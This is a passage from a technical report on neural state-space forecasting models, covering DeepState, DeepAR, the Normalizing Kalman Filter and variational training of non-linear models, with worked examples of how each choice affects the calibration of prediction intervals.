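The Kalman filter needs linear equations and Gaussian noise, but the matrices in those equations can change at every step and come from any source, provided that their values for time $t$ are set before $y_t$ arrives. The formulas from the first section still hold, with $F_t$, $H_t$, $Q_t$ and $R_t$ in place of the fixed matrices. *State-Space Modeling of Time-Varying Spillovers on Networks* (2025) calls this a standard fact about conditionally Gaussian models and relies on it for an emission matrix that contains the previous step's observations. A neural network can therefore set the matrices while the filter stays exact. The filter is exact in the sense that it computes the model's own distribution without approximation, but the model may still describe the data badly.

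### DeepState

Rangapuram and colleagues built their 2018 model, DeepState, on this principle. Each series has its own linear state-space model:

$$x_t = F_t x_{t-1} + g_t\,\xi_t, \qquad y_t = H_t x_{t-1} + b_t + \sigma_t\,\eta_t$$

Here $\xi_t$ and $\eta_t$ are standard normal, and $b_t$ is an offset. As in exponential smoothing, the emission uses the state from one step earlier.

The forecaster chooses the structure of the model by hand. For the seven-number weekly state from the first section, $F_t$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ selects the entry for the current weekday. The remaining parameters are the mean and spread of the initial state, the strength $\gamma_t$ of the shocks to the state, the observation noise $\sigma_t$, and an optional offset. For hourly data, Rangapuram and colleagues combined 24 hour-of-day entries and seven day-of-week entries into a state of 31 numbers.

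A recurrent network, here an LSTM, computes the remaining parameters from covariates $u_t$, which are side information such as the price, the day of the week or the product category. The LSTM updates a memory vector $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, u_t; \Phi)$, and a linear map turns $h_t$ into one raw number for each parameter. A final function maps each number into the parameter's permitted range. When a parameter must be positive, de Bézenac and colleagues, who reuse the design, apply $\log(1+e^{a})$ to the raw number $a$. All the series share the weights $\Phi$, but each gets its own parameters because its covariates differ.

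During training, the Kalman filter runs through each series with these parameters and returns its log-likelihood. The training objective is the sum of these log-likelihoods. Because the filter consists almost entirely of matrix arithmetic, standard software can differentiate the likelihood with respect to $\Phi$, and gradient descent adjusts the weights.

A forecast starts from the filter's distribution for the last state. The network then runs over the forecast period, which requires covariates that are known in advance, such as calendar dates and planned prices. The network's outputs define the future transitions and emissions, and simulation proceeds as in the first section. The joint forecast is a multivariate Gaussian with an exact formula, and Rangapuram and colleagues sample from it only for convenience.

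The review *Deep Learning-based Approaches for State Space Models* (Lin and Michailidis, 2024) classifies DeepState as a time-varying linear Gaussian model. Statisticians had long used such models but usually restricted how the parameters could vary, for example by letting them switch between a few regimes. The network lets the parameters, and therefore the width of the prediction intervals, vary much more flexibly.

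In the earlier local-level example, the filtered variance is 1, the state noise has variance 1 and the observation noise has variance 2, so the forecast variances for the next four days are 4, 5, 6 and 7. Suppose the retailer plans a promotion on the third day. If the network raises that day's observation-noise variance from 2 to 10, the third forecast variance becomes 14 and the fourth stays at 7. If it instead raises that day's state-noise variance from 1 to 9, the third is again 14 but the fourth is 15, because a shock to the level persists. Training the network on past promotions of many products can show which change fits better.

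As in the classical model, the interval width can't respond to the observed values, because the network never receives them. Two products with identical covariates and equally long histories get equally wide intervals. If the parameters depended on past observations, the width could respond and the filter would stay exact, as in the model with lagged observations in its emission matrix. But forecasts more than one step ahead would no longer be Gaussian, because the matrices would depend on future observations.

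### How DeepAR differs

DeepAR takes the opposite approach and feeds past values straight into the network. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, compute

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1},\, y_{t-1},\, u_t;\, \Phi), \qquad y_t \sim p\big(y_t \mid \theta(h_t)\big)$$

where $\theta(h_t)$ stands for the parameters of the distribution of the next value. There is no random hidden state, so training needs no filter. The version in the GluonTS library also takes in older values, such as those from 24 hours and a week earlier, according to Alexandrov and colleagues. During training the true $y_{t-1}$ is always available, but after the first forecast step the network receives its own random draws, a mismatch that Salinas and colleagues acknowledge.

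This difference affects how the two models handle noisy measurements. In DeepState, an observation affects the forecast only through the Kalman gain. Suppose a covariate marks a day when a meter was faulty, and the network raises that day's noise variance from 2 to 18. With a predicted level variance of 2, the gain drops from 0.5 to 0.1, so a reading 4 units too high moves the estimated level by 0.4 instead of 2. DeepAR receives the faulty reading as an ordinary input, and its weights have to encode how much to discount it.

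When a value is missing, DeepState's filter skips the update and the likelihood loses one term. DeepAR needs a number as input, so Salinas and colleagues replace the missing value with a draw from the model's own prediction.

DeepState also needs fewer network steps than DeepAR to sample many forecast paths. It runs its network once over the forecast period, however many paths the forecaster wants, and each path then takes only small matrix operations. DeepAR has to run its network separately for each path. For a 24-hour forecast with 200 paths, the number Salinas and colleagues use, DeepAR takes 4,800 network steps and DeepState takes 24.

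de Bézenac and colleagues add another objection, that autoregressive networks such as DeepAR fail to carry accumulated prediction errors into their forecast distributions. This seems too strong. Each DeepAR path feeds back its own random draw, so the paths can drift apart as the horizon grows. Salinas and colleagues treat it as an advantage that the network learns this growth from data. In a state-space model the equations determine it, which helps if they are roughly right and the data are few, and hurts if they are wrong.

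DeepAR is also more flexible than DeepState. Its output can be a negative binomial distribution for counts or a heavy-tailed Student's t, whereas DeepState's Gaussian gives some probability to negative sales. DeepAR can learn non-linear effects of past values, such as a spike today that makes a slump tomorrow more likely, but DeepState uses past values only through a linear filter.

*AI-Aided Kalman Filters* (2024) describes DANSE, in which a recurrent network uses past measurements to produce a Gaussian prior for the current state. The measurement is linear in the state, with Gaussian noise of known covariance, so each new measurement updates the prior by the Kalman filter's usual closed-form formula. DANSE has no transition model, so to forecast several steps ahead it would have to feed simulated measurements back into the network, as DeepAR does.

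### Can training recover the right noise?

An exact likelihood is useful for calibration only if maximising it leads to the right variances. Rangapuram and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known parameters. They used the day-of-week model to generate five groups of daily series. The groups had different initial states and different strengths of shocks to the state, but the same observation noise. Each series lasted six weeks, and they used the first four for training. The network's input was a label for the group, and an ideal network would output exactly the parameters that generated each series.

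The estimates improved as the number of training series per group rose from 20 to 140. The network recovered the means of the initial state exactly and the other parameters reasonably well. The observation noise $\sigma_t$ and the spread of the initial state were the hardest to recover, and the estimated spread settled at a constant value in every case. One likely reason is that four weeks contain only four readings for each weekday, so different ways of dividing the total variation between the initial spread, later shocks and measurement noise can fit almost equally well.

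These parameters help set the width of the intervals. In the local-level example, if a forecaster sets the observation-noise variance to 1 when it is really 2, the filter gives each observation too much weight and also understates its uncertainty. The 95% interval then covers 88% of outcomes one step ahead. By thirteen steps, shocks to the level dominate and coverage is back to 94%. An error in the observation noise reduces coverage mostly at short horizons, unlike the state-noise error in the first section.

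The test was also a favourable case, since the data came from the model that Rangapuram and colleagues were fitting. On real data, de Bézenac and colleagues had to set a minimum for the variance of the observation noise to avoid numerical failures in the filter's update. The minimum was 0.1 on three data sets and 0.01 on the others. They suspect that the parameters were overfitting the training data, and they note that the public implementation of DeepState recommends similar limits. Overfitting can drive the variance down because the log-likelihood contains the term $-\log r_t$, which grows without bound as the forecast variance $r_t$ shrinks. A network flexible enough to make the training errors tiny can therefore increase the likelihood by predicting almost no variance. Where the noise variance is held at the minimum, the forecaster's choice of that minimum partly determines the width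 of the short-horizon intervals.

### The Normalizing Kalman Filter

DeepState has two further restrictions: its forecasts are Gaussian, and it treats the series as independent once the covariates are given. de Bézenac and colleagues removed both in 2020 with the Normalizing Kalman Filter, or NKF. They keep a linear Gaussian model but apply it to transformed data:

$$x_t = F_t x_{t-1} + v_t, \qquad z_t = H_t x_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = f(z_t)$$

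Here $y_t$ is the vector of all the series at time $t$, and $f$ is an invertible neural network, so each observation corresponds to exactly one pseudo-observation, $z_t = f^{-1}(y_t)$. The state-space model describes the pseudo-observations. As in DeepState, a recurrent network computes the model's parameters from the covariates.

The network $f$ is a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible, differentiable steps that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one. Besher and colleagues name exact likelihoods and efficient sampling as the attractions of flows, and report that early forecasting models combined them with autoregressive networks. The likelihood comes from the change-of-variables formula. Where $f$ stretches space, it spreads the same probability over a larger volume and the density falls in proportion:

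$$p(y_t\mid x_t) = \mathcal N\big(f^{-1}(y_t);\, H_t x_t,\, R_t\big)\,\big|\det J_{f^{-1}}(y_t)\big|$$

The matrix $J_{f^{-1}}(y_t)$ contains the derivatives of $f^{-1}$ at $y_t$, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $f^{-1}$ changes volumes there.

This factor depends on the observation but not on the state. In the update step, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior for the state by $p(y_t\mid x_t)$ and divides by the integral of that product, so the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. This leaves the ordinary Kalman update for the observation $z_t$, which gives the exact Gaussian filtered distribution of the state. The same argument applies to smoothing, which computes the distribution of a past state from all the data, including later observations. Forecasters use smoothing to fill gaps in a series.

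In the likelihood the factor does not cancel. With $S_t = H_tV_{t|t-1}H_t^{\top} + R_t$ as the forecast covariance of the pseudo-observation, the log-likelihood is

$$\log p(y_{1:T}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big\{\log \mathcal N\big(z_t;\, H_t\hat x_{t|t-1},\, S_t\big) + \log\big|\det J_{f^{-1}}(y_t)\big|\Big\}$$

The first term is larger when the flow makes the data easier for a linear Gaussian model to predict. Maximizing this term alone would also favor a flow that squeezes all the data into a single point, where prediction is trivial. The second term prevents this because it falls towards minus infinity as $f^{-1}$ squeezes the data more tightly.

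The filter's exactness depends on the noise $w_t$ entering before the non-linear map $f$. If the noise came afterwards, as in $y_t = f(H_tx_t) + w_t$, applying $f^{-1}$ to the observation would no longer give a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise. With $f = \exp$, an observation could even be negative and have no logarithm. The density $p(y_t\mid x_t)$, viewed as a function of the state, would no longer have a Gaussian shape, and neither would its product with the prior. The next step would then start from a non-Gaussian distribution, and the filter would have no closed form. De Bézenac and colleagues point out that their model can still fit data whose noise comes afterwards, and they generated their artificial test data that way.

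*Amortized Filtering and Smoothing with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) instead trains a flow on simulated pairs of states and observations to approximate the filtering distribution itself. This allows non-linear models, but the filter is no longer exact.

The flow also has to take little computation to invert, so de Bézenac and colleagues chose the RealNVP architecture. Its basic step divides the vector into two parts, $a$ and $b$, keeps $a$ unchanged, and replaces $b$ with $b\cdot e^{s(a)} + t(a)$, where $s$ and $t$ are ordinary neural networks. Because $a$ is unchanged, one can undo the step by recomputing $s(a)$ and $t(a)$, subtracting $t(a)$ and dividing by $e^{s(a)}$, without inverting the networks. The logarithm of the volume factor for the forward step is the sum of the entries of $s(a)$. Reordering the entries between steps lets every series influence the others. Another architecture,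 Glow, would have needed four million parameters for a single reordering step on a data set of 2,000 series.

### An interval through a non-linear map

The simplest flow has one series and $f = \exp$. Suppose the filter's forecast for the pseudo-observation is $z \sim \mathcal N(0, 0.5^2)$. Its 95% interval is $\pm 1.96\times 0.5$, or −0.98 to 0.98. Applying the exponential to both ends gives the interval $[0.375, 2.66]$ for $y = e^z$. Because the exponential always increases, $y$ lies in this interval exactly when $z$ lies in the original one, so the coverage is still 95%. The PIT of every outcome is unchanged for the same reason. The density does change. At $y = 2$, the exponential stretches short intervals by a factor of 2, so the density of $y$ is half the density of $z$ at $\log 2$, as the formula requires.

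The new interval is lopsided, reaching 0.625 below the median of 1 and 1.66 above it. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as $y$ would have a 95% interval from −0.05 to 2.32. That interval would cover 95.4% of outcomes, but the other 4.6% would all fall above its upper end, instead of the intended 2.5%. A retailer who used the upper end to plan stock would run out almost twice as often as intended.

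The flow also lets the interval's width depend on recent observations, which isn't possible in DeepState. If earlier observations had moved the centre of $z$ from 0 to 1 without changing its variance, the interval for $y$ would run from 1.02 to 7.24 and be 2.7 times as wide. Many series also vary more at higher levels.

The interval for $y$ has the same coverage as the interval for $z$, so if the interval for $z$ covers only 85% of outcomes, the flow can't correct that. When the flow mixes several series, the ends of an interval for one series do not map to the ends of another interval, so the forecaster has to simulate by drawing pseudo-observations, passing them through $f$ and taking quantiles of the results.

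### What the flow contributes

To measure the flow's contribution, de Bézenac and colleagues replaced $f$ with the identity, which reduces the model to DeepState. They also tested an intermediate version that transforms each series with its own one-dimensional flow. This lets each series have a non-Gaussian distribution but allows no dependence between series. The table gives the CRPS-Sum (the score for the summed forecast, described in the previous section), averaged over three training runs. Lower scores are better.

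| Data set | No flow (DeepState) | Separate flows | Full NKF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates, 8 currencies | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Solar output, 137 stations | 0.415 | 0.405 | 0.320 |
| Electricity use, 370 customers | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Wikipedia views, 2,000 pages | 0.082 | 0.068 | 0.071 |
| Road traffic, 963 lanes | 0.123 | 0.102 | 0.10 |

The flow helped on four of the five data sets and made no difference for exchange rates. For electricity and traffic, most of the gain came from modelling the shape of each series' distribution. For solar output, nearly all of it came from mixing the series, which makes sense because the stations are in one US state and share much of their weather. Mixing brought no gain on the Wikipedia data, and de Bézenac and colleagues report that they have no satisfying explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the flows applied to each series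 separately used a different architecture and different learning rates. CRPS-Sum also can't be used to tell whether the intervals became better calibrated or only sharper.

A test on two artificial series shows more directly how the flow changes the shape of the forecasts. The data had a weekly pattern with three levels and strongly non-Gaussian noise that linked the two series. The model found the levels without the flow, but its forecasts formed Gaussian clouds around them. When the flow was added, the simulated values followed the curved shapes of the data, though de Bézenac and colleagues judged this by eye.

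### Forecasting with most of the data missing

The other experiment tested NKF on data with gaps. de Bézenac and colleagues deleted between 10% and 90% of the electricity training data at random, and the same share of the recent history from which each forecast started. They compared NKF with DeepAR, GP-Copula and KVAE. GP-Copula combines a recurrent network with a joint distribution for all the series, and KVAE puts a linear state-space model inside a variational autoencoder, which the next section explains. The scores are again CRPS-Sum.

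| Share missing | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NKF | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| GP-Copula | 0.024 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.092 | 0.094 |
| DeepAR | 0.023 | 0.045 | 0.068 | 0.079 | 0.097 | 0.145 |
| KVAE | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

NKF's score hardly changed until 70% of the data were missing. With 90% missing, it matched DeepState's score on complete data. DeepAR's score nearly doubled with only 10% missing. This is what we would expect if gaps only make the filter somewhat less precise, while DeepAR has to run on substitutes for the missing values.

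The data suited NKF, though. Electricity use follows strong daily and weekly cycles, and the model's state had 24 entries for the hours, seven for the days of the week and one for the level. Even two or three randomly timed readings a day are soon enough to estimate such a pattern. An outage that removes several consecutive weeks would be a harder test.

The closed formulas apply when the whole vector $y_t$ is missing. If a single meter fails, however, $f^{-1}$ lacks one of its inputs, and averaging over the missing value has no closed form when the flow mixes the series. De Bézenac and colleagues propose giving each series its own one-dimensional flow and using a joint Gaussian model with correlated noise to capture the dependence between series. Any subset of series can then be missing, but the model can represent only linear dependence between the pseudo-observations.

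### The price of exactness

In DeepState, a forecaster can inspect and even change the parameters of a series, because the state is in the units of the data. NKF loses this advantage because its parameters are no longer identifiable, meaning that different values can produce the same distribution of the data. In the worked example, $y = e^{z}$ with $z\sim\mathcal N(0, 0.5^2)$ gives the same forecast as $y = e^{z/2}$ with $z\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$, although the noise variance is four times as large in the second. This does not harm the forecasts or their calibration, but an estimated noise variance means little on its own. De Bézenac and colleagues suggest that limiting the flexibility of the flow might restore identifiability.

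They also used the same flow at every time step. The parameters of the Gaussian model can still vary with the covariates, but the flow can't, so a series whose noise has a quite different shape at weekends than on weekdays may be hard to fit. They propose making the flow depend on the calendar.

The most basic limit of both DeepState and NKF is that the state moves linearly once the covariates are given. The network can change the transition from hour to hour in response to the covariates, but not to the state. A heating system that switches on when a building gets cold violates this assumption, because the next temperature depends on the current one through a threshold. On the traffic data, NKF scored 0.10, worse than DeepAR's 0.055 and GP-Copula's 0.051, and de Bézenac and colleagues leave open whether the flow or the state-space structure caused the difference. A network could also replace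 the linear transition, but the integral in the prediction step would then generally have no closed form.

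## How are models with non-linear dynamics trained by variational inference?

A neural network can also compute the transition itself, so that the next state depends on the current one in whatever way the data suggest. The heating system with a threshold from the previous section then poses no problem. The model becomes

$$x_t \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_{t-1}),\,\Sigma_\theta(x_{t-1})\big), \qquad y_t \sim p_\theta(y_t\mid x_t)$$

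where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the transition and emission networks. Fitting it by maximum likelihood requires the probability of the observed series, which is an average over every path the state could have taken:

$$p_\theta(y_{1:T}) = \int \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t\mid x_t)\,p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{t-1})\,dx_{1:T}$$

The Kalman filter can compute this integral one step at a time because the state's distribution stays Gaussian, but a non-linear transition makes the distribution non-Gaussian. Suppose the current state is $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and the transition moves positive states towards 3 and negative states towards −3. The next state's distribution then has two humps, and computing the following one requires averaging a neural network over both, for which there is no formula. Kitagawa's numerical grid would work only for a state with at most about four dimensions. Particle methods,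 which the next section covers, approximate the integral with weighted samples. Variational inference replaces the likelihood with a lower bound that is easier to compute and trains the model by maximising that bound.

### The evidence lower bound

Let $q(x_{1:T}\mid y_{1:T})$ be any distribution over state paths that is easy to sample from and to evaluate. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the integral turns it into an average over $q$. Gedon, Wahlström and colleagues (2020), in *Deep State Space Models for Nonlinear System Identification*, then apply Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

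$$\log p_\theta(y_{1:T}) = \log \mathbb E_q\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(y_{1:T},x_{1:T})}{q(x_{1:T}\mid y_{1:T})}\right] \ge \mathbb E_q\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{1:T},x_{1:T})}{q(x_{1:T}\mid y_{1:T})}\right]$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag (2015), in *Deep Kalman Filters*, split it into a sum over time steps. The model is a product of transitions and emissions, so if $q$ is also a product, with one factor $q(x_t\mid x_{t-1},y_{1:T})$ per step, the logarithm separates:

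$$\mathrm{ELBO} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_q\big[\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x_t)\big] - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_q\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_t\mid x_{t-1},y_{1:T})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{t-1})\big)\Big]$$

At $t=1$, the distribution of the initial state replaces the transition. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\mathbb E_q[\log(q/p)]$, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The reconstruction term is high when states drawn from $q$ explain the observations well. The divergence term penalises states that are unlikely under the transition. When both distributions are Gaussian, the divergence has a closed-form expression, which gives much less noisy gradients than a sampling estimate would.

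The amount lost by using the bound is itself a divergence. *Semi-Implicit Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) gives the identity for a recurrent model, and in general it is

$$\log p_\theta(y_{1:T}) - \mathrm{ELBO} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_{1:T}\mid y_{1:T})\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid y_{1:T})\big)$$

The bound is therefore exact when $q$ is the true posterior, the distribution of the states given the data.

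In one step of the local-level example, the predicted level is $\mathcal N(100,2)$, the observation noise has variance 2, and the observation is 104, which has an exact log density of −3.61. Using the Kalman filter's posterior for the level, $\mathcal N(102,1)$, as $q$ gives a reconstruction term of −2.52 and a divergence of 1.10, so the ELBO is also −3.61. Using the prediction $\mathcal N(100,2)$ as $q$ instead makes the divergence zero but lowers the reconstruction term, and therefore the ELBO, to −5.77.

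### Inference networks

An inference network takes a series as input and outputs the mean and standard deviation of each state under $q$. All series share the network's weights $\phi$, because finding the best $q$ separately for each series would be slow. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $\phi$ together.

Gradient descent then needs to know how the reconstruction term changes with $\phi$, although that term is an average over random draws whose distribution depends on $\phi$. The reparameterisation trick moves the randomness outside the network:

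$$x_t = \mu_\phi + \sigma_\phi\,\epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

With $q=\mathcal N(102,1)$ and a draw of $\epsilon=0.5$, the sampled state is 102.5. If $\epsilon$ is held fixed, raising the mean by 0.1 raises the sample by 0.1, so the sample can be differentiated with respect to the mean in the ordinary way. Each training step draws a path of states this way, evaluates the ELBO on it and updates both sets of weights. One path per series is often enough.

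In a state-space model, once $x_{t-1}$ is known, only the current and later observations add information about $x_t$. Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag (2016), in *Structured Inference Networks for Nonlinear State Space Models*, therefore built an inference network that combines the previous sampled state with a recurrent network running backwards from the end of the series. They first tested it on 5,000 series from a known linear model, for which a Kalman smoother gives the exact answer. The network's state estimates became as accurate as the smoother's, and the variational bound became tight.

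They then trained the same non-linear model on piano music with different inference networks. On one collection, the test negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 8.47 with the backward network, 9.19 with a network that used the whole series but treated the states as independent over time, and 9.38 with a network that used only past observations. A poor approximation to the posterior thus produced a worse model as well as worse estimates of its states.

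### What each model makes random

The deep Kalman filter of 2015 stores all its memory in the random state. Krishnan and colleagues designed it for medical records, to estimate how a patient would have fared without a drug, so its transition also depends on external actions. Their deep Markov model of 2016 has the same basic form, with gates that let some parts of the state change linearly and others non-linearly. Because past observations don't enter the transition, a missing value can be left out of the reconstruction term.

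Other researchers added randomness to recurrent networks. *Learning Stochastic Recurrent Networks* (Bayer and Osendorfer, 2014) introduced STORN, which feeds independent standard normal draws into the network as extra inputs. *A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data* (Chung, Kastner and colleagues, 2015) introduced the variational recurrent network, in which the distribution of each draw depends on the network's memory, and the draw then feeds back into that memory. The stochastic recurrent network in *Sequential Neural Models with Stochastic Layers* (Fraccaro, Sønderby and colleagues, 2016) stacks a state-space model on top of a recurrent network whose memory doesn't receive the random states.

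| Model | Network memory | Distribution of the random state $x_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| STORN | $h_t=f(h_{t-1},y_{t-1},x_t)$ | Standard normal, independent over time |
| Deep Kalman filter, deep Markov model | None | Depends on $x_{t-1}$ |
| Variational recurrent network | $h_t=f(h_{t-1},y_t,x_t)$ | Depends on $h_{t-1}$ |
| Stochastic recurrent network | $h_t=f(h_{t-1},u_t)$ | Depends on $x_{t-1}$ and $h_t$ |

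The input $u_t$ in the last row can be an external variable or the previous observation. *Dynamical Variational Autoencoders* (2020), a review, calls these the driven mode and the predictive mode. When forecasting in predictive mode, the model has to use its own simulated values as inputs.

These models were mostly built to generate speech, music and handwriting. On recordings of one speaker, Chung and colleagues measured an average log-likelihood of about 9,516 for their model, 9,188 for a version whose draws did not depend on the memory, and 7,413 for an ordinary recurrent network with a Gaussian-mixture output. On handwriting, making the draws depend on the memory made almost no difference (1,354 against 1,353). These results don't show whether forecasts many steps ahead are well calibrated.

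### A forecasting model in detail

Li, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Deep State Space Model for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, adapted the stochastic recurrent network to forecasting. In this report's notation, their model is

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, y_{t-1})$$

$$x_t \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_{t-1},h_t),\,\Sigma_\theta(x_{t-1},h_t)\big)$$

$$y_t \sim p\big(y_t\mid T_\theta(x_t,h_t,u_t)\big)$$

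The function $f_\theta$ is a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and $T_\theta$ outputs the parameters of the observation's distribution, which was Gaussian in the experiments. The state has ten dimensions. External variables $u_t$ enter only the emission, because Li and colleagues found that adding them to the transition could worsen the forecasts. However, one of their transition formulas still includes $u_t$.

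The inference network computes $q(x_t\mid x_{t-1},y_t,h_t,u_t)$. Its inputs include no observations after time $t$, so the bound generally can't become tight. During training, Li and colleagues average the ELBO over five sampled paths, partly to obtain a tighter bound. Averaging makes the gradients less noisy but doesn't change the bound's expected value.

A small network weights the external variables. It receives a constant input and outputs one number per variable, which a softmax turns into positive weights that sum to 1:

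$$w = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{NN}(\text{constant})\big), \qquad \tilde u_t = w\odot u_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\tilde u_t$ replaces $u_t$ everywhere in the model. The same weights apply at every time step. To test them, Li and colleagues added three series of noise to the real inputs for electricity prices, electricity load and air pollution in Beijing. The noise received low weights in all three tasks, while hour of day and wind direction were among the variables that mattered for pollution. But the weights are only a rough guide to importance, because a softmax never outputs exactly zero and later layers can amplify an input that a small weight has shrunk.

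To forecast, the model first runs through the history to obtain $h_T$ and a distribution for $x_T$. Each simulated future then repeats four operations at every step:

1. Update the memory $h$ with the previous value of the series.
2. Draw the next state from the transition.
3. Draw the external variables from their own forecast distributions. A known quantity, such as a public holiday, always takes its known value.
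4. Draw the observation from the emission.

Li and colleagues simulate 1,000 paths and compute prediction intervals from them. In their tests, they represented an uncertain input by a normal distribution centred on the value that actually occurred, with a standard deviation that rose from 0 to 1 in standardised units over the forecast period. This setup is easier than the practical problem, because a real weather forecast can be wrong by several degrees in the same direction on every path.

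After the first forecast step, the "previous value" in the first operation is the model's own draw, so each sampled path needs its own run of the recurrent network, as in DeepAR. A faulty reading also enters $h_t$ directly. Li and colleagues' equations therefore don't support their claims that the network needs to run only once per forecast and that the model is more robust to noise than DeepAR because past targets are not direct inputs.

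The paper also reports that uncertainty grows realistically with the horizon, based on plots in which the intervals for air pollution widen over the week. Any model that keeps adding state noise and feeding back its own samples should produce some widening. Checking whether the intervals widen at the right rate requires their coverage at each horizon, which the paper doesn't report. Its main numerical comparison uses the CRPS, which a later section covers.

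### When the approximate posterior is too narrow

The loss $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is an average over $q$, so it is large when $q$ puts probability on states that are very unlikely under the posterior. It can remain small even when $q$ gives almost no probability to some plausible states. When $q$ can't match the posterior, the $q$ that minimizes the loss therefore tends to be too narrow. For example, a Gaussian $q$ may cover only one peak of a posterior that has two.

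Treating the states as independent over time has a similar effect. In the local-level model, the best $q$ of this kind gives each level in the middle of a long series a variance of 0.4, when the correct value is 0.67. It gives the last level, where forecasts start, a variance of 0.67 instead of 1. The direct effect on forecasts is small. The one-step forecast variance falls from 4 to 3.67, and the 95% interval covers 94% of outcomes.

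The damage to the learned noise variances is much larger, and it can make forecasts too wide even though the posterior is too narrow. The bound is tightest when neighbouring states are almost independent given the data, which happens when the state noise is large relative to the observation noise, so maximising the bound favours such parameters. In the example, with unlimited data, training would settle on variances of about 2.4 for the state noise and 1.1 for the observation noise, instead of the true 1 and 2. An exact Kalman filter with those values would still give one-step intervals the right coverage, but its forecast variance at 13 steps would be 33 instead of 16, and its 95% interval at that horizon would cover more than 99% of outcomes.

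### When the network ignores the state

Models with a separate memory can also suffer posterior collapse, in which the sampled states carry no information about the data and the emission comes not to depend on them. The memory $h_t$ already summarises the past observations and is a direct input to the emission, so the model can often predict $y_t$ well without the state. The inference network can then copy the transition's distribution, which brings the divergence term to zero while barely worsening the reconstruction. Fraccaro and colleagues saw this collapse begin in their experiments, when the inference network copied the transition's distribution instead of using later observations.

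After a collapse, the state no longer carries shocks from one step to the next. A model like that of Li and colleagues then becomes essentially DeepAR, in which the emission supplies all the randomness and sample paths diverge only because the sampled values are fed back into the memory. In a model whose memory takes only external variables as input, recent observations would stop affecting the forecast, and the errors at successive steps would be independent. Prediction intervals for totals over several steps would then be too narrow whenever the real errors persist.

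Fraccaro and colleagues responded by building the transition's predicted mean into the inference network, so the network only has to learn how the data should change that mean. Krishnan and colleagues raised the weight on the divergence term gradually from 0 to 1 over 5,000 updates, to give the model time to learn to use the state. Some implementations keep an adjustable weight $\beta$ throughout training, as *LatentTrack* (2026) does for its variational recurrent baseline. A permanent weight below 1 makes the best $q$ too narrow, because it gives each observation too much influence. In the one-step example, $\beta=0.5$ has the same effect as halving the observation-noise variance, and the best $q$ becomes $\mathcal N(102.67,\,0.67)$ instead of $\mathcal N(102,1)$.

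### Variational models of 2026

Recent work changes where the randomness enters, what the states mean and how fast training runs. *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (Frion, Drumetz and colleagues, 2026) builds on Koopman theory, in which a suitable change of variables makes a non-linear system linear, though the new system generally has infinitely many dimensions. A network learns a finite-dimensional approximation. It maps the last 96 values to a Gaussian distribution over a 128-dimensional state, and a fixed matrix $K$ then moves the state forward, $x_t=K^t x_0$. Part of the network is a normalizing flow, so the density of each future value has an exact formula and training needs no ELBO.

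The main training loss is the squared error of sampled forecasts, and any variance in the samples increases it. Without an added likelihood term, the learned variances therefore collapse to zero. The transition also has no noise, so all the uncertainty comes from the starting state. For stability, Frion and colleagues optionally add a penalty that keeps $K$ close to a rotation, and a rotation leaves the total variance of the state unchanged. Forecast intervals can then widen only if $K$ moves variance between coordinates or the flow stretches it.

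On six standard data sets with a horizon of 192 steps, the model had the lowest CRPS on two and came second to a diffusion model on the other four. In one plotted solar power example, the observed values were outside the 90% interval for much of the forecast. Frion and colleagues also measured the ratio of predicted spread to actual error on satellite images, after fitting the starting distribution to several observations. The ratio, ideally 1, was 1.04 for the forest area used in training and 0.83 for a new one. If the errors were Gaussian and the predicted spread was too small by the same factor everywhere, a ratio of 0.83 would mean that 95% intervals contained about 90% of the observed values.

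*Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (Chang and Kim, 2026) addresses the loss of identifiability that also affected the Normalizing Kalman Filter. In a Gaussian model, mixing the states and adjusting the other parameters to match can leave the distribution of the data unchanged, so a single state has no fixed meaning. In their model, all the hidden randomness comes from non-Gaussian shocks whose distribution varies with known context, such as the calendar, and each shock drives only its own state. Chang and Kim prove that, under these and some further conditions, the data determine the states up to their order, scale and offset.

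On simulated series with real dynamics, the recovered states had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true ones, against 0.61 for the best competitor, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs. TimeMixer, a network designed purely for prediction, forecast better, with a lower CRPS on all five real data sets. The theorem requires a fixed observation-noise variance, and the inference network treats the shocks as independent over time. Both restrictions could distort the intervals.

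Training speed is the concern of Bansal, Chen and Scott (2026), in *Scan-Parallel Variational Inference for event-driven Latent Jump Models*. Their state decays smoothly and jumps at random moments, which suits household electricity use, where appliances switch on and off. Normally a computer must process the jumps in order, because each one starts from the state that the last one left. Bansal and colleagues divide the state into blocks and give every update within a block the form $x\mapsto ax+b$. Two such updates combine into another of the same form,

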